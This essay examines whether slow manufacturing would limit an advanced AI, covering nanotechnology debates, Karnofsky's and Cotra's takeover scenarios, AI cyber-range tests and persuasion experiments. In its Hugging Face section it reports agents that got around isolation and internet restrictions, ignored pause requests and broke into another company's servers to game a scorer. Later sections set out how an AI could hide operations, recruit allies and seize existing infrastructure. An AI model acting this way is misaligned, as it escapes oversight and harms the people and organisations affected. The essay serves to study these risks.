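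According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, a nanofactory would still need electricity, cooling and a supply of simple hydrocarbons. Machines that copied themselves outdoors, without a prepared supply, would also have to collect scarce elements, and *Grey goo is unlikely* notes that a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A new drug made in a nanofactory would still need trials in people, and a new car could still have faults that take years to appear.

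### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a family of carbon molecules, thought assemblers were physically impossible. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which Smalley and Drexler argued about this.

Smalley objected in 2001 that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so the machine would not need to hold each one.

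Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. If the machine used real ones, he wrote, it would need water, and it could not make anything unstable in water. Living things cannot make steel or silicon crystals. If the machine worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that people had failed to find for centuries.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors would carry the molecules, and the machinery would keep them apart until they reached the right place, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a particular reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could choose different molecules or make something else.

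In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. The atoms have to follow a particular path as they rearrange, and a robot arm can control only a few of their movements. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make "a very, very short list".

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had never proposed. Philip Moriarty, an experimental physicist at the University of Nottingham and a critic of Drexler, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of the idea. Smalley also overstated the need for water, since some natural proteins work partly outside it.

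His point about the list of reactions is much harder to answer. Drexler could support individual reactions with calculations, but that does not show how many others would work. Moriarty calls Drexler's choice of materials careful and clever, but he also does not see why the method should extend to nearly every element. A short list might still be enough for a machine that copies itself, but that machine could make only a few kinds of product and would replace far fewer factories.

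### Heat, friction and water

The physicist Richard Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, made more detailed objections on his blog, Soft Machines. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he wrote that Drexler's proposals do not obviously break physical laws. He added that cells prove machines can work at this scale, but cells are soft and wet, and they exploit the random motion that Drexler's rigid machines would have to resist. He listed the main difficulties in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*.

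At room temperature, everything small shakes. The typical wobble of an arm's tip is:

wobble = √(k × temperature ÷ stiffness)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A tip held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a tenth of an atom's width. With a hundredth of that stiffness, it wobbles by about an atom's width. Jones accepted Drexler's calculation that an arm could be stiff enough, but pointed out that the arm's mountings would wobble too, and that nobody had simulated a complex machine in which every part wobbled.

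Surfaces cause other problems. A small machine has a lot of surface for its volume, and atoms at a surface often rearrange. Some tiny diamonds, for example, form a graphite-like outer layer. Surfaces that slide past each other also produce heat, and Jones cited simulations with more friction than *Nanosystems* had estimated.

Water and oxygen would damage the machinery's exposed, reactive parts, so it has to work in an extremely good vacuum while still taking in raw material. If a machine takes in a billion molecules to copy itself, and its valve lets in one wrong molecule for every million right ones, a thousand contaminants get inside. The molecular pumps in cells are much less selective than this machine would need, and they work only because they are flexible.

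Supporters have replied to most of these points. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, called them known research problems, "not showstoppers". Most small diamonds keep their structure if other atoms, such as hydrogen, cap their surfaces. Experiments have shown extremely low friction between surfaces whose atoms don't line up. Sealed housings would protect the gears from the surroundings. A commenter on *The hard limits of hard nanotech* added that laboratory microscopes already position atoms at room temperature despite the shaking.

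The valve is a smaller problem for a desktop factory than for a robot in the bloodstream, because the factory can use ordinary equipment to purify its raw material first. But all these replies concern single parts or effects. Jones was asking whether thousands of parts would work together, and no calculation or experiment had shown that they would.

### The 2006 assessment

*Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), by the US National Research Council, first considers self-assembly, in which molecules find their places by random motion. This works well for simple structures, but it has no way to correct mistakes. If each joint has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a structure with a million joints has a 37 percent chance of being perfect, and one with ten million has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Complex products therefore need additional measures, such as removing faulty parts at each stage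 or restricting how the parts can move.

The committee reached no verdict on Drexler's factories. His arguments used accepted science, but hardly any experiments existed to test them. The committee concluded that the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed and the energy efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also noted that modelling a stable structure does not provide a way to build it. It recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations.

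The estimates in *Nanosystems* therefore remain calculations that nobody has refuted or confirmed. Rintamaki (2024), who was more sympathetic, reached a similar view in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*. He thought the mathematics worked well enough to be interesting, even if the machines turned out slower and weaker than Drexler suggested, but he found only a handful of relevant experiments.

### What laboratories have built

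Researchers have worked towards molecular machines with several different methods.

| Method | What researchers have made | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopes that move atoms | IBM's initials in 35 xenon atoms (1990); single silicon atoms lifted out of a surface and put back by mechanical force alone (2003); a one-kilobyte memory (2016) | A complex three-dimensional object |
| Protein engineering | Sensors for explosives; a rotating motor that zinc switches off | A programmable machine that builds in other materials |
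| Folded DNA | Cubes, spheres and flasks; a device that targeted tumours in mice | Stiff, general-purpose machinery |
| Synthetic chemistry | Molecular axles and lifts; an arm that moves a molecule from one place to another | An arm that can build a copy of itself |

The silicon experiment in 2003 showed that mechanosynthesis can work for at least one kind of atom on one surface, at 78 kelvin. Rintamaki lists the next milestones as a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. As of 2024, he knew of no motor made by mechanosynthesis.

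Protein design has advanced much faster. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to two of its developers and to David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer. Up to 2026, most progress in molecular machinery came from this kind of wet chemistry, and much less came from the rigid machines described in *Nanosystems*.

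These results make some form of programmable molecular manufacturing look achievable eventually, since cells already do a version of it and engineers are learning to modify the parts. The case for rigid machines that work in a vacuum is weaker. They seem consistent with physics, but running a factory is so far beyond moving one silicon atom that nobody knows whether the remaining problems can be solved. The least certain claim is that such machines could make almost any product at the speeds in *Nanosystems*.

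### Yudkowsky's fast route

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, could develop molecular nanotechnology very quickly. A comment on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes an early version of the argument. In it, the system learns to predict how proteins fold, then orders custom-made molecules from commercial laboratories. These combine into something like an artificial ribosome that accepts instructions. This machine builds a second generation of machines, which builds a third, which builds diamond-like machines.

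In 1981, Drexler had suggested starting from proteins. Yudkowsky added the claim that enough intelligence could replace most of the trial and error. His essay *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines a civilisation that thinks far faster than the beings it observes, and that works out their physics from very little data. On this view, people need many experiments because they learn so little from each one. A superintelligence could also choose only designs whose behaviour it could predict. Yudkowsky used this route as an example of what would be possible. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, argues more generally that people can expect a superintelligence to win a conflict even if they don't know how it would win.

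The route needs no new factory at the start, but its steps still have to happen in order. Somebody orders the molecules, a laboratory makes them, a courier delivers them, the molecules assemble, and somebody tests whether the result works. Suppose these steps take two weeks and people take another two to analyse the result. The table gives the total time for four generations of machines, based on these invented durations.

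| Rounds of experiment per generation | Analysis at ordinary speed | Instant analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 10 | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 | 31 years | 15 years |

As with chip yields, avoiding rounds saves far more time than analysing them faster. Later generations of machines might need less time per round, because the existing machines would make the next set of parts. Those who disagree about speed therefore disagree mostly about how many rounds a superintelligence would need.

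### How many experiments can foresight replace?

AlphaFold 2 is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side. Working out one protein's structure used to take months or years in a laboratory, and the software made much of that work unnecessary. Critics had doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and no such collection exists for artificial ribosomes or diamond-like machine parts. Protein designers still make and test batches of candidates, because some of them don't fold or bind as predicted.

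The main attempt to build with diamond went badly. titotal (2023), a computational physicist who simulates matter at the nanoscale, reviewed it in the post on which the commenter quoted Yudkowsky. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, hoping to sell nanofactories by 2030. Most of its published work was theoretical. One paper examined a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The calculations showed that the pair would bond to the surface easily, but that pulling the tool away would take less energy if the pair came off with it. In simulations, a version of the tool with germanium at its tip failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later, more advanced simulation found that the germanium tool always worked, which titotal found hard to believe. Simulations of this single step had produced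 opposite results, and only an experiment could show which was right.

Moriarty's group, the only experimental team in the project, gave up on diamond after ten months. The researchers could not get a clear image of the diamond surface, so they could not have told whether they had placed an atom on it. Only one group had ever imaged that surface. Moriarty's team moved to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and made a tiny mechanical switch.

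titotal uses this story to show how practical obstacles catch theorists by surprise. It also suggests something that better foresight could have done. A system that had read all the research on surfaces might have noticed how rarely anyone had imaged diamond and recommended silicon from the start, which would have saved the ten months. It could not have produced the missing images by thinking, though it might have designed a better microscope for someone to build.

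titotal gives more general reasons to expect many rounds. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for large groups of atoms, so every simulation relies on approximations, and the good ones can take weeks on a supercomputer. In the laboratory, people have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out what went wrong with the last experiment. At the 2023 rate of research, titotal guessed that Drexler's machines would take at least 60 years, if they ever worked.

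Commenters replied that this estimate barely affects Yudkowsky's argument, because titotal had assumed that AI would not rapidly improve itself. Others said that a superintelligence would not need diamond machines to be dangerous. That reply is a fair defence of the general warning, but it means this route no longer counts as evidence for it. Another commenter argued that if an example chosen for its clarity fails, people should be at least slightly less confident in the conclusion it was meant to support.

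Foresight could replace the most experiments in the first generation, which is made of proteins, because researchers have the most data about proteins. But a working programmable machine is much more complicated than a correctly folded protein, and success in the first round would be surprising. The step from wet, soft machines to dry, rigid ones is more doubtful still. Jones wrote that he could not see how anyone would make it, since they need incompatible environments, and neither Drexler nor Yudkowsky has published a design detailed enough to test. A timetable of weeks needs nearly every prediction in all four generations to be right the first time, which the evidence so far makes unlikely. A timetable of years is easier to imagine for an AI system that could run automated laboratories, though someone would have to build the laboratories first.

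Supporters have been too optimistic before. In 2004 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, said a working fabricator was plausible within a decade. Those forecasts were for human researchers, so they are of little use in estimating how fast a superintelligence would be, but they show how easily people underestimate work they have never tried.

titotal thinks that people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project. A commenter replied that an AI system that could work unnoticed might be content to wait for months, or even years.

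## An attack on Hugging Face and other plans that need little new hardware

Slow production limits only plans that need something produced. An AI system might gain money, information or control over computers by using machines, factories and people that already exist, without waiting for a turbine or building a first nanofactory. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face within days, using only computers that were already running.

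### Choosing a plan by its critical path

Suppose an actor can reach the same goal in two ways (the numbers are invented). One plan needs new equipment, with 20 weeks of thinking and 60 weeks of waiting for deliveries and construction. The other uses equipment that exists but belongs to other people. It needs only 10 weeks of waiting, but 100 weeks of thinking to work out how to get the use of it. If all the steps follow one another, the time to reach the goal is:

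time = the shortest, over all plans, of (waiting + thinking ÷ s)

Here s is how many times faster thinking has become. The table gives each plan's length in weeks.

| Speed of thinking | New equipment | Existing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 110 |
| 2 times faster | 70 | 60 |
| 10 times faster | 62 | 20 |
| Takes no time | 60 | 10 |

At ordinary thinking speed, the actor's quickest plan is to build new equipment, which takes 80 weeks. If thinking were instant, the actor would switch to a plan that takes 10 weeks, an eightfold speedup. Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only 1.33 for the original plan. Faster thinking favours plans that consist mostly of thinking, and in this example the second plan becomes quicker once thinking is more than 1.6 times as fast.

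However, the two plans may not be equally good. Some goals, such as a larger supply of electricity, need construction under any plan. The quicker plan may also be more likely to fail, and a failed attempt warns everyone else.

### Karnofsky's argument

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described a plan of this kind in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He asked whether AI systems could overpower people, leaving aside whether they would want to. He assumed that they would be no more capable than skilled people working remotely.

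He assumed that training such a system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The same number of calculations as training would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run 300 million copies for one year. Those copies would be a workforce about 6 percent as large as the world's working-age population. A company that had trained the system could run them on the computers it used for training, so it would need no new ones. The figures are assumptions about an AI system arriving around 2036.

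The copies could earn money by trading or research, rent more servers, and recruit human allies by paying, deceiving or threatening them. The allies could then rent property for what Karnofsky called an "AI headquarters", which would look like an ordinary business from outside.

The later part of the plan may need production. Karnofsky expected the headquarters to build factories and military equipment, take control of equipment that other people had built, or develop weapons such as dangerous germs. Only taking control of existing equipment needs almost no new hardware. The other options would have to wait for construction or experiments, although the AI systems could do the early, digital part of the work before any construction was visible.

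### Five days in July

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on test problems to measure how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some got around both restrictions.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what happened next. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The later dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

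| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8, late evening | Agents begin to exchange messages in large numbers |
| 11, early morning | An agent gets into Hugging Face's systems |
| 11, afternoon | Agents control some of its servers, and hundreds have joined |
| 12, early morning | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop running |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 | Hugging Face makes the attack public |
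| 19 | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents took a little over two days to get in and about another half day to take control of servers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew an AI agent was responsible but not whose it was.

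The agents did face one ordinary delay. On 10 July, some of them asked for access to private data collections on Hugging Face. A few got permission, and others got no reply. By the next morning, an agent had found a way in that needed no permission, so it avoided waiting for approval, as xAI had with its turbines in Memphis.

Hundreds of agents also coordinated better than Mieczkowski and colleagues' tests of dependent programming tasks would suggest. Searching for a weakness is easier to divide than such tasks, because one agent's success helps all the others. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. They divided the work, and some gave up their own task to find out something useful to the group. They also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues still think the group achieved things that a single agent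 of similar ability could not have, even in a much longer run.

### What the agents wanted

The agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better test result. They already had the answers to their problems but believed an automated scorer would reject those answers because of how the agents had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents hoped that data on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

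The agents were wrong about OpenAI's scorer, which did not check how they found their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI thinks that its training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and that the agents hardly ever gave up on a problem. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed with each other.

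This account of the motive is based mainly on the agents' recorded reasoning. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

The attack is good evidence that AI agents can organise a large digital operation on other people's computers within days. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of Karnofsky's plan, because the agents lost access to Hugging Face after two days, they acquired no equipment, and neither investigation found a plan to take power.

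Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, nevertheless thinks the attack was more than halfway to an AI takeover. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes a route that depends even less on new hardware than Karnofsky's. A group of agents would first keep a hidden operation running inside the AI company that made them. The company would go on buying chips and training better models, which the group would recruit. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group would come to control it. If governments and armies depended on the company's systems by then, the group might be able to take power over them as well.

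In this scenario, people build all the hardware, for their own reasons and at the usual speed. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step, the hidden operation, within about six months. The later steps would take as long as the company needed to train new models and its customers needed to become dependent on them. One commenter listed other possible routes, including nanotechnology, extraordinary persuasion and a sudden takeover by robots, and thought most would not be available within six months.

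### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer networks by themselves. It builds simulated company networks, gives a model a starting point and a goal, and records how far it gets. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The results for the later version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5 come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the results for the third network date from December 2026.

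| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

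The first two networks had weak protection. Zero Energy had much stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). They spent five months building it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

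Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. One model upgrade cut the run time by nearly two thirds, but a better model could not have cut the delivery time of an electrical transformer by as much.

The simulations were easier than most real attacks in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make public versions of the models refuse such work. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding. It was also small, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models might have done better, though, with larger budgets or better supporting software. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the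 test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### Fourteen minutes of persuasion

A plan that uses existing people has to influence them, and AI systems now do this better than experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical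 conversation took 14 minutes. The table shows how many points the human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how many points further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
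| Elite debaters after training against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Speed explains most of this lead. The AI systems answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead over the trained debaters disappeared. Faster writing fitted more claims into the conversations without shortening them. Participants could rarely tell which claims were false, and false ones persuaded them about as well as true ones.

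In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 7 pence and AI raised it by 21 pence.

When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. An AI system that needed lasting support would have to keep people listening to it.

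AI has a larger advantage in how many people it can talk to. A canvasser who held 14-minute conversations for eight hours every day would need about 80 years to reach a million people. An AI system with enough computers could talk to all of them at once, if they agreed. But the participants in the experiments had signed up for paid surveys, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that access to people and their attention may limit persuasion more than skill does.

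The experiments also tested whether people would change a rating or give away a few pence, which is far easier than deciding to break the law or work for a stranger for months. An AI system might need to persuade only a few people with authority over a factory or a power station, but the study did not measure how well it could do that.

### Hiring people to do physical work

An AI system that has no robots and cannot persuade people to help it may still be able to pay them to build things. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky noted that it could sign contracts and send money electronically, or have human allies do so.

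Hiring people brings back the waits that the digital part of the plan avoided. Employees have to finish their old jobs, learn the new one and sleep. The motor in the workshop example takes ten weeks to arrive no matter who pays for it, so that project would still take 13 weeks even with instant thinking. Renting an existing factory avoids construction, but the new customer has to wait behind earlier orders, and a new product usually has many faults at first, as at the car plant. An AI system could hire a thousand people at once, which would speed up work that divides easily but would hardly shorten a long chain of steps.

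A larger workforce also makes a secret harder to keep. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of becoming suspicious and telling the authorities, the chance that none of n people does so is 0.99^n, which is 90 percent for 10 people, 37 percent for 100 and 5 percent for 300. The chance per person would be much lower if the work looked like an ordinary job and few of the workers knew its purpose. Work that needs special equipment or dangerous materials is harder to disguise.

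### Switching off the computers

A digital plan runs on computers that need electricity and sit in buildings somebody owns, so people could turn them off. Something close to this happened at Hugging Face. The attack shrank when many of the agents stopped, probably because some outside process had ended their runs, and the company could then lock out the rest.

But people have to notice an attack before they can stop it. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents had entered Hugging Face, and agents were active in OpenAI's own systems during that time. Karnofsky argued that AI systems could also spread across many sites, or acquire enough weapons and human allies to make people hesitate to attack them. Dependence on a system also makes it harder to switch off. A company can cancel a test within minutes, but a hospital or an electricity grid that relies on the same AI system needs a replacement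 first, and preparing one may take months unless people have kept a working alternative.

Several companies and governments have powerful AI systems, so one group's systems might help to stop another's. Karnofsky replied that this would not help if the systems cooperated with each other against people. The July attack gives his reply some support, since agents with different tasks worked together without anyone asking them to. But about 95 percent of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the attack is weak evidence about whether systems from rival companies would cooperate. OpenAI also thinks the cooperation came from its own training, in which agents sometimes had to work as a team.

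Defenders can also use fast AI to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them. They have the advantage of knowing their own network, and they can do much of the work before an attack begins. But an attacker needs only one way in, and a defender's repairs often wait for testing, approval and a convenient time to restart the machines. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with weaknesses "within hours, not days". An organisation that needs a week would be too slow against a model that needs 15 hours, even if its own AI wrote the repair instantly. AISI plans to test models against active defenders, which would show more about who gains from faster thinking than the results so far.

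### Taking over what already exists

Even a successful digital attack may not give anyone lasting power, because machines wear out and power stations need fuel and staff every day. If a group controlled many computers and a tenth of those still working failed each year, 59 percent would still work after five years without replacements. The group could therefore postpone the slow work of making chips, but it would need people or robots to keep the electricity on from the first day.

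People who seize a government in a coup face the same problem, and they usually solve it by taking over an existing army, treasury and civil service. They still need soldiers and officials to obey, but most people may go on doing their usual jobs because they are afraid, need the pay, or don't know who is giving the orders. An AI system that controlled a company's or a government's communications might get the same cooperation. It could then have existing factories produce what it needed, so the years of production would come after it had gained control instead of before.

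The possibility that an AI system could take over existing equipment is the strongest reason to doubt that slow construction protects people, though no experiment has tested it. Breaking into a network is much easier than running a country's industry through it, and workers who discovered that an AI system was in control could stop work. How much the system could take over also depends on which equipment people have connected to computers. A plan that needs thousands of new robots today might need no new ones in ten years, if factories and armies have bought enough robots by then.
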